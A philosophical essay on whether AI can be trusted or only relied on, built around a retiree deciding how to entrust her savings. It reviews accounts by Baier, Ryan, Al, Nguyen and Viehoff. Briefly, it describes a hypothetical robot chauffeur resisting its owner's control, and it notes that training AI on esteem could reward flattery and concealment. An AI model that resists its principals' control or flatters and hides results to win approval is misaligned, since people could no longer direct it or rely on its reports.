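# Can a machine be trusted? Trust, trustworthiness and the delegation of decisions to AI

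## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most philosophers who write about trust treat it as a kind of reliance with something added. To rely on something is to count on it when making plans, and people rely on bridges, timetables and the weather as well as on each other. Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence because several of the proposed additions, such as goodwill or the ability to take on a commitment, are things that a machine may not have. If trust requires one of these and an AI system lacks it, people can rely on the system but cannot trust it, however well it performs.

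Suppose Maria is 64 and has $200,000 in savings. She could hire a human financial adviser, ask a chatbot for recommendations and carry them out herself, or give an AI agent access to her accounts. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as making a payment or placing a trade, as well as producing text, so it could move the $200,000 without Maria doing anything further. The human adviser is the place to start because philosophers have developed their accounts of trust mainly for dealings between people. Carolyn McLeod writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* that most of these philosophers would accept talk of trust in robots, governments or science only where it shares important features with trust between people.

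### Reliance and betrayal

Many philosophers take their idea of reliance from Richard Holton. On his 1994 definition, which McLeod quotes, to rely on something happening is to plan on it, to "work around the supposition" that it will happen. Suppose Maria gives notice at work for next June, on the supposition that her adviser will by then have arranged a monthly income from her savings. She is relying on him, even if she has real doubts that he will manage it, because she has built her plans around his doing it.

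That definition does not require a relationship between the two parties. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could set their clocks by his regular habits. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down. By contrast, Baier wrote, "the trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." She also noted that reliance can outlast trust. Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food at the local shop may still have to buy food there, and they may rely on new security guards to deter poisoners, but they no longer trust their fellow shoppers.

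In everyday English, "trust" can mean little more than reliance, as when people say that they trust the car to start or the ice to hold. Paul Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, calls this the predictive sense of the word, which means relying on an outcome and believing that it will come about. Maria could plainly trust a chatbot in this sense, as she trusts her car, but the debate over machines is about a different sense.

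Later writers mostly kept only the first half of Baier's remark. They took the risk of betrayal as the mark of trust, and Holton included a readiness to feel betrayed in his account of trusting someone. Rowland Stout, in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* (2022), points out that Baier wrote "or at least let down", and that most of the literature ignores the difference between the two. In one of his examples, a goalkeeper trusts a defender to stop the ball at the near post, the defender fails, and the goalkeeper feels let down but hardly betrayed. In another, a journal editor whose author misses an agreed deadline may feel resentment or annoyance, but a sense of betrayal would be out of place. If the author finishes the paper and sends it to a rival journal, the editor may well feel betrayed. Stout explains the difference by arguing that betrayal is a breach of loyalty, and that only some of the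 joint undertakings in which people trust each other depend on loyalty.

The distinction also applies to Maria's adviser. If he forgets to file a transfer form, he has let her down. If he has promised to act for her alone and then steers her into a fund because its manager pays him a commission, he has betrayed her. She trusted him in both cases. Stout seems right about this, so trust requires only that the adviser could let Maria down, not that he could betray her.

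Whether an adviser betrayed a client's trust is also a separate question from whether he did the job. Edward Hinchman, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, uses "disappointed" more narrowly than Baier, to mean only that the trusted party did not do what he was trusted to do. On that usage, an adviser who does what Maria trusts him to do only because someone coerces him has betrayed her trust without disappointing it. He can also disappoint her trust without betraying it. Suppose he promises to buy a particular bond for her on Monday, learns that morning that the issuer is in trouble, and holds off because the purchase would hurt her. He has not done what he promised, but on Hinchman's view he can still have been true to the promise. Maria therefore could not tell whether he had honoured her trust from a record of his kept and unkept promises alone.

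Some philosophers reject the idea that trust is a kind of reliance. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* argues that practical reasons can support reliance in a way that they cannot support trust. If only one adviser in Maria's town will take on a client with $200,000, she has a reason to rely on him but no reason to trust him. Most philosophers still think of trust as reliance plus something more.

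### Trusting someone to do something

People rarely trust anyone with everything. The political theorist Russell Hardin described trust as generally a relation with three parts, "A trusts B to do X", and most of the literature follows him. Maria may trust her adviser to choose funds but not to draft her will. Baier preferred "A trusts B with C", where C is something A values. Her version shows how much discretion the trusted party usually has, because someone who takes care of a thing has to judge what its care requires. He can also overstep. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it, which is untrustworthy however kind the intention. An adviser who rang Maria's children to discuss their inheritance would be overstepping in the same way.

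Some philosophers think that the two-part form, "A trusts B", is more basic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets out Faulkner's argument from infants, who trust their mothers without having any task in mind. That may be true of infants, but the three-part form is more useful for Maria because her options differ in what she would hand over. She would give the adviser or the chatbot a say in her decisions, and she would give the agent control of the money.

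McLeod gives three widely accepted conditions for trust: vulnerability, competence and willingness. Maria is vulnerable because she could lose savings that, at 64, she has little time to earn back. Baier adds a less obvious vulnerability, which comes from the adviser's discretion. He can harm her and disguise it, because a fund he chose for the commission looks to Maria much like one he chose mistakenly but in good faith.

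Maria must also be able to count on the adviser's competence, which covers more than finance. Karen Jones, another philosopher of trust, counts moral skills as part of competence, such as knowing what honesty amounts to in a given situation. An adviser lacks this kind of competence if he sincerely believes he need not mention his commissions unless a client asks.

Finally, the adviser has to be willing to do what Maria trusts him to do. Philosophers agree on this much, but they dispute whether any kind of willingness is enough or whether it must come from the right source.

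These conditions fit the usual cases, but McLeod allows for exceptions. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while believing that he may well abuse their trust, hoping this will make him more responsible over time. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and it is not a sensible basis for choosing someone to look after a life's savings.

### Monitoring and constraint

Maria can make herself less vulnerable by watching her adviser closely or limiting what he can do, but past some point she no longer trusts him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts another person to drive straight home from work but then secretly follows the car the whole way, and by then seems no longer to trust the driver.

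In *How much do you trust me?*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023) turn this intuition into a theory in which trust comes in degrees. The intensity of someone's trust depends on how much she expects to gain from relying on the other party and on how little monitoring she intends to do. Monitoring here means checking the work and stepping in to correct it, and it counts only where the truster gives something up to do it, as when a professor spends three hours of her week supervising a doctoral student. If two clients have the same stakes and the same confidence in their adviser, the one who reads a quarterly statement trusts him more than the one who spends every Sunday going through his trades.

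Loi and colleagues distinguish evidence of past success from supervision during the job. Without this distinction, every careful person would count as incapable of trust. Maria can investigate an adviser thoroughly before hiring him, decide that he is sound, and then let him work unsupervised.

Constraints raise a harder problem than monitoring does, because a penalty agreed in advance need not involve any watching. *Trust and Contingency Plans* (Chae 2023) describes Andy, who is always late but promises his friend Abby that he will be on time for dinner at an expensive restaurant. Abby tells him that he will pay for the meal if he is late. Chae thinks Andy has reason to feel hurt, because he has given his word and Abby is treating him as someone to be managed. By contrast, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a parent who buys extra insurance before lending a teenager the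 car has not stopped trusting the teenager. One plausible difference is that the insurance pays for a crash without putting any pressure on the driver, whereas Abby wants her threat to change what Andy does.

Chae's argument is most convincing for friendship and marriage, the source of these cases, and less convincing for paid services. A client owes her adviser much less faith than a friend owes a friend, and it would be odd to call Maria distrustful because her contract had a penalty clause. A weaker claim is more plausible: the more of the adviser's good conduct the penalties alone would secure, the less of it Maria is trusting him for.

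A client who checks everything may still be sensible, though she takes back much of the work she was paying someone else to do. People can also decline to rely on someone without distrusting him. Maria might turn down an adviser because his fees are too high, while thinking him entirely honest.

### Trustworthiness, and trust with good reason

Trust is an attitude, in this example Maria's, while trustworthiness is a property the adviser has or lacks whatever she thinks of him. Her trust can therefore be assessed in two ways. McLeod calls trust justified when the truster has good reason for it, and well-grounded when the trusted party is in fact trustworthy.

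Trust can be justified without being well-grounded, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose Maria looks the adviser up on the official register, talks to several of his long-standing clients and reads ten years of audited returns. Everything appears to be in order, but only because he has forged the returns and coached the clients. Her trust is justified, since she checked as carefully as anyone could reasonably expect, but it is not well-grounded, because he is dishonest. If she had instead picked an honest and able adviser by tossing a coin, her trust would have been well-grounded but not justified.

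The relation between trustworthiness and reliability is less clear. Something is reliable, as a clock can be, if it performs as needed at a known rate under stated conditions. McLeod calls trustworthiness a kind of reliability but says it is not obvious which kind. A trustworthy adviser is competent and willing, and whether he needs anything more depends on which account of trust is correct.

### Three families of accounts

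McLeod sorts the accounts into three families, which differ over what has to lie behind the adviser's willingness.

Risk-assessment theorists hold that people trust someone whenever they judge the risk of relying on that person to be low, and that a person is trustworthy if he is willing, for whatever reason, to do what others trust him to do. These theorists do not try to separate trust from reliance, and Jones and others criticise them for this. On their view, Maria should ask how likely the adviser is to do the job well and keep doing it.

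Defenders of motive-based accounts also require the right kind of motive. For Baier this is goodwill, and for Hardin it is an interest in keeping the relationship going, which leads the adviser to count Maria's interests among his own. Most of them hope the motive will explain why trust, unlike reliance, leaves people open to betrayal, although Hinchman classes Hardin with those who reduce trust to a belief in reliability. On these accounts, Maria should ask why the adviser would look after her money.

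The third family of theories bases trust on norms or commitments, that is, on what the truster may rightly expect of the trusted party. Katherine Hawley bases it on a commitment the trusted party has, while others base it on the trusted party's readiness to treat someone's counting on them as a reason to act. On this view, Maria would ask what the adviser has undertaken to do, or what he owes her, and whether he will do it.

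The three questions get the same answer in many cases, but not in all. Suppose an adviser puts every client into cheap, suitable funds only because he is afraid of losing his licence. He is indifferent to Maria, and if the regulator closed tomorrow he would sell her whatever paid him best. A risk-assessment theorist can call him trustworthy for as long as the regulator stays open. Baier would say that Maria can rely on his fear, as the shoppers rely on the guards, but that this is not trust. He passes Hawley's test, which requires only that he act in accordance with his commitments, whatever his motive. Margaret Urban Walker, who also bases trust on what people may rightly expect of one another, lists fear of penalties among the motives that a trustworthy person can have. But Jones, whose later work belongs to the same family, rules out indifference, because someone who does not care about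 Maria is unlikely to see her counting on him as a reason to do anything. Because of such disagreements, some philosophers have concluded that trust is several different forms of reliance, though McLeod reports that most are still looking for a single account.

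## The view that machines can be relied on but not trusted

On most motive-based and commitment-based accounts, a trusted party needs something besides a good record, and many philosophers think no machine has it. If they are right, Maria could sensibly rely on the chatbot or the AI agent but could not trust either, and she would be confused if she thought she did. Ryan (2020) defended this view in *In AI We Trust* by examining each component of trust and considering whether an AI system could meet it.

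Ryan was answering a group of experts who advised the European Commission. In April 2019, after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments, the group presented the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The experts wanted people to be able to trust the designers and companies, the social setting in which the technology operates, and the technology itself, though they admitted that people do not usually call machines trustworthy. Ryan rejects only trust in the technology itself. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, had already objected to the experts' draft in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, which it wrote with a group of Swiss researchers.

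A defender of the guidelines could reply that "trustworthy" is just a label for AI that meets a list of requirements, as "organic" is for food. Ryan would answer that nothing can deserve trust unless it is the kind of thing people can trust, and he thinks AI is not that kind of thing.

### Five components and three accounts

Ryan lists five components of trust and compares them across what he calls the rational, affective and normative accounts. These correspond roughly to the risk-assessment, motive-based and norm-based families.

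| Component | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Can AI meet it, according to Ryan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the trusted party will do the task | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Belief that the party is competent | Required | Required | Required | Yes, moral competence aside |
| Vulnerability to what the party does | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
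| Possible betrayal | Not required | Required | Required | No |
| Motive | Any | Goodwill | Commitment to the relationship | No |

The top three rows raise few problems. Ryan cites a survey of 1,000 Americans in which half were fearful about AI, but he points out that people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too. He treats competence mostly as an engineering problem, since chess programs that were weak in the early 1990s now beat champions. Maria would be vulnerable to an agent with access to her $200,000 because it could do her a great deal of harm.

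Ryan discusses betrayal using a thought experiment by the philosopher Herman Tavani. Tavani imagines owning a self-driving car with a humanlike robot chauffeur. His wife needs to get to hospital, so he orders the robot to go through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani feels let down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, since the robot could not freely have done anything else. Ryan concludes that only full moral agents can betray anyone, and that Tavani's trust in the robot was misplaced from the start.

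Requiring the possibility of betrayal is probably too strict, since Stout's examples showed that people can trust someone who could let them down but not betray them. Relaxing the requirement does little to show that machines can be trusted, though. If an adviser forgets to file Maria's transfer form, he lets her down because he should have remembered. Whether a program that fails to file the form has also let her down depends on whether it was answerable to her as the adviser was.

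The argument therefore depends mostly on motive. On the affective account, the trusted party must be moved by goodwill and by the thought that someone is counting on them. Ryan argues that AI cannot feel anything, so nothing matters to it, and it cannot care whether Maria loses her savings. On the normative account, the trusted party must understand what others expect, be free to judge whether meeting the expectation would be right, and be someone it makes sense to blame. In Ryan's example, a man asks a friend to keep a secret, then reveals that he has a politician locked in his basement. The friend should go to the police, and someone who could not see this would not be a candidate for trust. Ryan thinks AI does not meet the normative standard because nobody can hold it morally responsible, though other philosophers dispute whether trust requires that.

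AI does meet every requirement of the rational account, but Ryan responds that this account describes reliance, not trust. He supports this with a case from Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions, much like the adviser who fears losing his licence. On the rational account his staff can trust him, which seems wrong. Ryan also borrows two points from Onora O'Neill. First, people sometimes trust those with a poor record, as when they agree to an amnesty or a peace treaty. Second, competent people with the same evidence should agree on how reliable someone is, but nobody expects them all to trust the same people.

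Ryan's whole argument depends on rejecting one of the options in his own list of components, that the motive does not matter. If he accepted it, AI would qualify for trust. I think his arguments show that people often mean more by "trust" than a prediction, but not that using the word in the predictive sense is a mistake. The treaty example is also weaker than it looks, because treaties often provide for inspectors.

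### From narrow AI to general-purpose agents

Ryan limited his claim to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. The guidelines were about narrow AI, and general AI, which could handle unfamiliar tasks without human help, was still speculative. A 2026 agent that can read Maria's statements, compare funds, fill in a transfer form and explain its choices is not narrow in his sense, whether or not it counts as general.

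Some of his reasons do not apply to such an agent. He described a machine's emotional reactions as pre-defined and programmed, and its actions as following criteria or rules from its design. Developers of language models do not write a rule for each response. The behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of text, and it often surprises them. It is also harder to argue that an agent has no grasp of what Maria expects when it can restate her expectations and point out where two of them conflict.

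His central premise, however, was that AI feels nothing, and a wider range of abilities does not refute that. An agent's claim to care about Maria would not refute it either, since the agent learned to write from people who say such things. The premise may well be true of present systems, but it now needs an argument that does not rely on their being simple.

### Betrayal and bad luck

If trust differs from reliance partly because it exposes people to betrayal, people might treat a risk of betrayal differently from an equal risk of bad luck. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) tested this with 145 students in the Boston area. Each decision maker chose between a certain $10 and a risky option that paid either $15 or $8.

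In the trust game, another participant chose between $15 for each of them and $22 for themselves with $8 for the decision maker. In a second version, a draw of marbles determined the outcome, so the other person still received $15 or $22 but had no choice. The simplest version had only the draw and no second person.

The experimenters asked each decision maker for the lowest probability of getting $15 at which he or she would give up the certain $10. If the real probability was at least that high, the gamble went ahead, and otherwise the decision maker got $10, so no one could gain by misstating the figure. The real probability was about 29%, because 9 of the 31 people who could take the $22 chose the even split instead. For the draws, the experimenters then made 29 of 100 marbles white.

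The average threshold was 0.37 for the simple draw, 0.32 for the draw with a passive recipient, and 0.54 when a person decided. The gap between the last two figures was statistically significant. Bohnet and Zeckhauser explain it with a formula for the threshold $p$, where $U$ is how much the decision maker values each outcome:

$$p = \frac{U_{\text{sure}} - U_{\text{bad}}}{U_{\text{good}} - U_{\text{bad}}}$$

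For someone who cares only about the money and values each dollar equally, the threshold is (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or about 0.29. The threshold rises if betrayal makes the bad outcome worse than its cash value. At a threshold of 0.54, getting $8 from a betrayer would feel about as bad as getting $4 by chance.

 

Other explanations fit the same figures. People may dislike giving up control, judging a stranger's character, or owing a gain to a stranger's kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser favour betrayal as the explanation because, in other experiments, employers paid to punish workers who had taken a high wage and then shirked, which none of those dislikes would explain. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later ran a similar comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and again found that thresholds were generally higher when a person decided.

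None of the participants in the 2004 experiment faced a machine. An AI agent is not much like either a bowl of marbles or a student who stands to gain $7 by taking the larger share. Even if people demanded the higher threshold from an agent, we would learn how they feel about its failures, not whether it can betray them. The experiment supports the claim that people distinguish betrayal from bad luck, but it leaves open whether a machine's failures are one or the other.

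### Goodwill, the participant stance and responsiveness

The case against trusting machines is only as good as its account of what trust adds to reliance. Durán and Pozzi (2025) call this addition the "extra factor" in their survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. Philosophers have proposed several candidates for it.

Baier held that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill. Karen Jones, in early work from 1996, described trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that they will respond favourably to the thought that someone is counting on them. Holton objected that relying on goodwill is not enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Goodwill does not seem necessary either. Maria's adviser might find her tiresome and still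 look after her money scrupulously because he takes his duties seriously. If she can trust him, a machine's lack of goodwill is not enough to show that it can't be trusted.

Holton proposed that to trust someone is to rely on them from the participant stance. The notion of that stance comes from P. F. Strawson, who distinguished treating people as responsible, with resentment and gratitude, from managing or predicting a thing. Someone who trusts in Holton's sense is ready to feel betrayed if the other person fails her, whereas the trickster would feel only frustration if his victim saw through him.

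But Holton's account describes the truster's attitude, and people can take that attitude towards the wrong things. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, mentions owners who called their robot vacuum cleaners "crazy" or "sick". He argues that as people depend more on AI, they become more likely to feel betrayed by it. He concedes that dependence alone is not enough, because nobody resents a tornado, and adds that some AI systems have rudimentary states about things in the world. Such states seem far too little to make resentment appropriate, since even a navigation system has states about roads. Holton's account therefore needs a further explanation of who is a fit target for the stance.

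Trust-responsiveness is one candidate. In Jones's later work and a 2017 paper by Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on them to do something as a reason to do it. Pettit had earlier suggested that this might work even on selfish people, because most people want others to think well of them. An adviser who knows that Maria trusts him, for example, could lose her good opinion by letting her down.

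This account can seem too demanding. Suppose the adviser would have filed the transfer form on time whether or not Maria was counting on him, because he had signed a contract. Calling him less trustworthy for that would be strange. A defender can reply that her trust need only be one of his reasons, and that it would matter if the others no longer applied.

### Trust as a way of moving people

In *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023), the philosopher Pepijn Al bases his argument against trust in AI on responsiveness. He starts with the purpose of trust. People need one another's help and are vulnerable because it may not come. Unlike cars and the weather, people can respond to what others expect of them. Telling a friend "I'm counting on you" gives the friend an extra reason to help, though not always a decisive one, and so makes the speaker a little less vulnerable.

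Trusting a car does not make it less likely to break down. Al points out in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary for general readers, that trusting YouTube's algorithm does not improve its recommendations either. Because trust makes no difference in such cases, he concludes that people are only relying on these systems.

The argument is stronger than Ryan's in at least one respect, because it explains why the difference between trust and reliance is worth keeping. It also addresses the objection that people trust many things that are not human. Al accepts that people can trust dogs and hospitals, because dogs and hospital staff can respond to trust. Ryan, by contrast, puts a dog that tears up the couch in the same class as a broken lift. But Al also holds that a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy even if it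 delivered perfect care, and many patients would disagree.

Like Ryan, Al limits his claim to narrow AI. A language model is a harder case than a car because it can process the sentence "I am counting on you". Suppose Maria types that to the chatbot, and it asks about her debts, rechecks its figures and suggests that she show the plan to a human adviser. Expressing her trust has made her less vulnerable, which is what Al thinks trust is for.

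The chatbot may not have responded to a reason. The words may simply be associated with more careful answers in its training text, or the chatbot may be reacting to the size of the stakes, as a navigation system might pick a gentler route for a driver who reports a passenger with a broken leg.

Some of this could be tested. If the chatbot is sensitive to Maria's counting on it, the effect of her saying so should survive a change of wording, and it should disappear when the sentence only occurs in an email she has pasted in. The effect should be weaker when she faces the same stakes but says that an accountant will check everything. It should be overridden when she is counting on the chatbot to help her hide income from the tax office. The answers should also get better, not just warmer. A chatbot that failed these tests would be reacting to a form of words, like the parrot that Al contrasts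 with a trustworthy dog.

Chen and Ryan would still not be satisfied by a chatbot that passed. Chen holds that responsiveness to trust requires conscious awareness that someone is counting on you, and Ryan would say that Maria's trust still did not matter to the machine. Al could agree with them, and add that dogs and hospital staff are conscious while chatbots are not. But then his argument would rest on the same premise about feeling or awareness as Ryan's, and no longer on the function of trust, which the chatbot would be serving.

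Chen thinks engineers might build something like responsiveness by including other people's esteem in an AI system's reward function, the score that its training pushes it to increase. The danger is that flattery and concealment also win esteem. Pettit's mechanism has the same weakness in people, since an adviser who wants Maria to think well of him may be tempted to hide a bad quarter's results from her. The mechanism works only if he has to deserve her good opinion to keep it, and a client who cannot judge the advice is badly placed to ensure that.

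### Responsibility and the word "distrust"

Ryan also has a practical objection to the phrase "trustworthy AI", which he fears diverts responsibility from the companies that build and use these systems. Some philosophers, such as Andreas Matthias, have argued that when a machine learns, nobody controls it enough to be responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that a carmaker could not escape responsibility for a crash by saying that the car had made its own decision. He wants people to say "reliable AI" instead and reserve their trust for companies and the individuals in them.

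He is surely right about the carmaker, but it is less clear that the phrase causes the harm. The experts behind the guidelines used it while also calling for mechanisms to ensure responsibility and accountability. A company could use "reliable" just as easily to avoid blame. *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, an article on AI in medicine, raises a related worry about ethics washing, in which organisations use ethical language to look good without changing what they do. That is a reason to check what a company means by whichever word it uses.

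Giving up "trust" may also mean giving up a form of criticism. Durán and Pozzi, following Hawley, note that distrust involves a moral criticism which a lack of trust does not. Patients neither trust nor distrust their doctors to repair their cars, because car repair is not a doctor's business. If machines are likewise outside the scope of trust, they are outside the scope of distrust too, and Viehoff (2023) raises this as an objection to accounts that confine trust to agents. Yet people have reason to want the word "distrust". Chen cites the algorithms that judges and parole officers use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, which have shown bias against marginalised groups. Calling such a system "unreliable" does not quite capture what is wrong with it, because it might produce the same unfair scores every time.

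Ryan can answer that defendants should distrust the company that built the algorithm and the court that uses it. That is a good answer when defendants know who the people involved are and what they did. It is less helpful to Maria. If her agent keeps steering her towards one expensive fund, she has good grounds for suspicion even if she cannot tell whether the cause is the company that trained the model, the firm that sold her the service or a flaw that neither has noticed.

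## The view that trust needs no motive in the trusted party

Some philosophers think trust depends mainly on the truster's attitude to what she relies on. The thing she relies on need not have goodwill, make commitments or know that she exists. On their accounts, Maria can distrust the agent itself, whoever is behind its choice of fund. Juri Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, calls these accounts non-agential and contrasts them with the agent-centred accounts of Baier, Jones and Hawley. If a non-agential account is right, people can trust today's machines, and much simpler things too.

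### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

C. Thi Nguyen gives the most developed of these accounts in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. On his view, trusting something to do its part means having an attitude of not questioning that it will. Likewise, trusting a source of information on some subject means not questioning what it reports. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground, but he examines it before each step. On a pavement, he walks along thinking about other things. Nguyen would say that he relies on the ground in both places but trusts it only on the pavement.

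The truster is disposed both to accept straight away that the thing will do its part and to turn aside doubts about accepting it. Nguyen borrows this structure from Holton's work on willpower, in which a resolution is an intention to do something plus a second intention not to let anything deflect the first. Someone who has resolved to run every morning does not reopen the question because it is drizzling. Trust resists small doubts in the same way, so a walker does not start to distrust pavements because of one uneven slab. Strong evidence can still overturn trust.

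The definition concerns particular performances, so someone can have general doubts about a thing and still trust it. A psychologist who studies how memory fails still trusts her own memory of what she had for breakfast as long as she doesn't question it. Someone may also investigate thoroughly before trusting. A climber can decide to trust a rope because it has held him many times, and in doing so he decides to stop questioning whether it will hold.

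Trust of this kind requires more than being convinced that something is safe. Many beginning climbers know that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use, yet halfway up a wall they cannot stop worrying about the rope. Arno Ilgner, who trains climbers, has them climb slightly above their last anchor point and jump off, over and over, until they are bored and stop thinking about the rope.

Nguyen believes the same attitude makes up much of people's trust in one another. After another driver lost control and hit him head-on, he still relied on other drivers and thought no worse of the average driver's goodwill, but he could no longer drive without suspicion. If trust were just a belief about other people's motives, he would have lost none of it. Jones could reply that trust, on her early account, is a feeling of optimism, which a crash can destroy without changing someone's opinions. The case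 therefore counts more clearly against theories that treat trust as a belief than against every theory that involves motives.

He does not want to replace the agent-centred accounts. He thinks there are at least two forms of trust, and that people often combine them, as when a patient stops questioning her doctor because she is sure he means well. *Hinge trust* (Coliva 2025) is more radical and draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*. It describes a basic trust in people, objects and one's own senses that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs, and denies that this trust is reliance with something added.

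### Betrayal by ropes and memories

Nguyen accepts Baier's idea that a readiness to speak of betrayal is a sign of trust, so he has to explain how a rope could betray anyone. He starts with the way people say that their hands or their memory betrayed them, although a memory has no goodwill and makes no promises. Their thinking depends so closely on memory that when it fails, it feels as if a part of themselves has stopped working. Nguyen calls this reaction alienation and regards it as a type of betrayal or something close to it.

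People can also come to trust outside things in the same way, by no longer questioning them. A violin, a wheelchair or a smartphone can become so much a part of how someone acts that its failure provokes a similar reaction. Nguyen calls this outlook the integrative stance, to compare it with Holton's participant stance. People take it towards parts of themselves, and towards teammates and tools that are supposed to work with them as a unit. Taking this stance towards the rope does not require thinking it morally at fault when it fails.

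He also quotes people who have lived through earthquakes. Betty Berzon wrote that being betrayed by the ground felt like "the ultimate treachery" and that she needed weeks to recover. She still had to rely on the ground during those weeks, so she had lost something other than reliance.

One of Nguyen's own examples is a problem for his account. He says that if his bookshelf collapsed he would be deeply annoyed but would not feel betrayed, because the shelf is not integrated into how he acts. Yet he presumably does not question the shelf each time he puts a book on it, so by his definition he trusts it. Integration seems to explain the feeling of betrayal, but people can stop questioning things they never integrate. Nguyen could reply that the unquestioning attitude is a tool for integrating things and does not always succeed. That seems reasonable, but it means that some of what he counts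 as trust would not leave us feeling betrayed when it failed, which is the sign of trust he took from Baier.

### Ladders, e-trust and quasi-trust

Tallant (2019), in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, agrees that people really trust inanimate objects and that most theories of trust wrongly leave this out. But he disagrees with Nguyen about what such trust involves. According to Viehoff, Tallant's view is that people who trust a ladder attribute to it features that only an agent has, so their trust is genuine but mistaken. Someone who fully understood what a ladder is would speak of trusting it only metaphorically. Nguyen's climber doesn't make this mistake, because he attributes to the rope only the ability to hold him. If Tallant is right, Maria can trust her AI agent but shouldn't, however well it works, unless it really has the features she attributes to it.

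Mariarosaria Taddeo uses the term "e-trust" for trust in digital settings. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, quotes her as describing trust in digital technologies as "delegating and refraining from supervision". This account requires less than Nguyen's. Maria could hand her accounts to an agent and never check on it, but still lie awake questioning what it was doing. She would then meet Taddeo's description of trust but not Nguyen's.

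The related idea of "simple trust", from Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, requires a person to be willing to rely on a system and to plan to do so without seeking more information about what it can do. They call the trust "reflective" if the person also believes this is appropriate.

*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) describes Mark Coeckelbergh's notion of quasi-trust, or virtual trust, as based on a robot's appearance of trustworthiness. Maria could e-trust a program that moves her money overnight, but if it had no name or voice, she would have little basis for quasi-trust. She could quasi-trust a warm and attentive chatbot but not e-trust it, checking its every sum. Quasi-trust may accurately describe many people's dealings with chatbots, but a confidence trickster also appears trustworthy, so the appearance gives Maria no reason to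 rely on a chatbot.

### What people say about trusting AI

Ordinary speakers seem comfortable with the idea of trusting AI. According to Viehoff, Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman found that a large majority of participants were willing to judge whether AI agents were trustworthy and to trust them. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a preprint in which participants said that "I trust the AI" made sense and sounded natural, but did not say so of "I trust the moon" or "I trust the number five". The preprint also suggests that people think AI can have good intentions.

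These results make it hard to argue that people who talk of trusting AI are misusing the word by other speakers' standards. But they give Nguyen only limited support. If people speak of trusting AI because they think it can mean well, they are treating it as an agent, which fits Tallant's diagnosis better. And if AI has no intentions, their trust rests on a false belief. The moon is also a poor test of Nguyen's account, since hardly anyone relies on it to do anything in particular. Ropes, ladders and navigation systems would be better comparisons. If participants found "I trust the rope" as natural as "I trust the AI", and denied that ropes have intentions, Nguyen would have much stronger support.

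Malle and Ullman's work also provides some evidence against Ryan's fear about responsibility. Viehoff reports that the people who thought AI could be trustworthy were no more likely than others to hold it fully morally responsible. But someone who avoids that mistake when a researcher asks about it may still make it when an app loses her money.

People's stated trust may not match their behaviour. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study, also a preprint, in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either.

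Usage alone can't settle the philosophical question, because a common way of speaking may be mistaken. Viehoff draws a comparison with Pluto, which stopped counting as a planet in 2006 when the International Astronomical Union adopted a new definition. The reasons for that definition came from theories of how planets form, not from how people used the word. He treats trust as a problem in conceptual engineering, which asks what concept would be best for people to have. Usage still sets a limit, since a definition that dropped everything people care about in trust would define something else.

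### Viehoff's four tests

To avoid assuming either side's answer, Viehoff takes four tests that philosophers on both sides mostly accept.

| Test for a concept of trust | Agent-centred accounts | Non-agential accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Does it separate trust from reliance? | Yes, by adding an expectation about the other party's goodwill, response or commitment | Yes, by adding that the truster has stopped questioning or monitoring |
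| Does it explain how trust can be rational and how people come to cooperate? | Yes, because people who know that others are counting on them have a reason to help | Yes, because settling a question frees attention and lets people coordinate their plans |
| Does it fit people's feelings when trust fails? | Yes for serious cases, though "betrayal" is too strong for minor lapses | Yes, if the feeling can be shock at a sudden reversal |
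| Does it leave room for distrust, and for neither trust nor distrust? | Yes; on Hawley's view, distrust means thinking that someone has a commitment and not relying on them to meet it | Yes; on Nguyen's view, distrust means actively questioning, and the neutral state is openness to questioning |

Viehoff finds no clear winner on any of the four, but the accounts do have opposite implications for particular cases. If Kant's neighbours had stopped thinking about whether he would take his walk on time, Nguyen would have to say that they trusted him, although Baier's example was meant to show that they did not. Agent-centred theorists class both a shaky bridge and a phone that someone uses all day as objects of mere reliance, although people deal with the two very differently.

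The two views seem to tie on both the reliance test and the explanation test. The reason people have to help someone who is counting on them explains cooperation between people well, but it doesn't explain why anyone would stop checking a calendar app. Non-agential accounts easily explain the calendar case but are less able to explain Al's point about friends.

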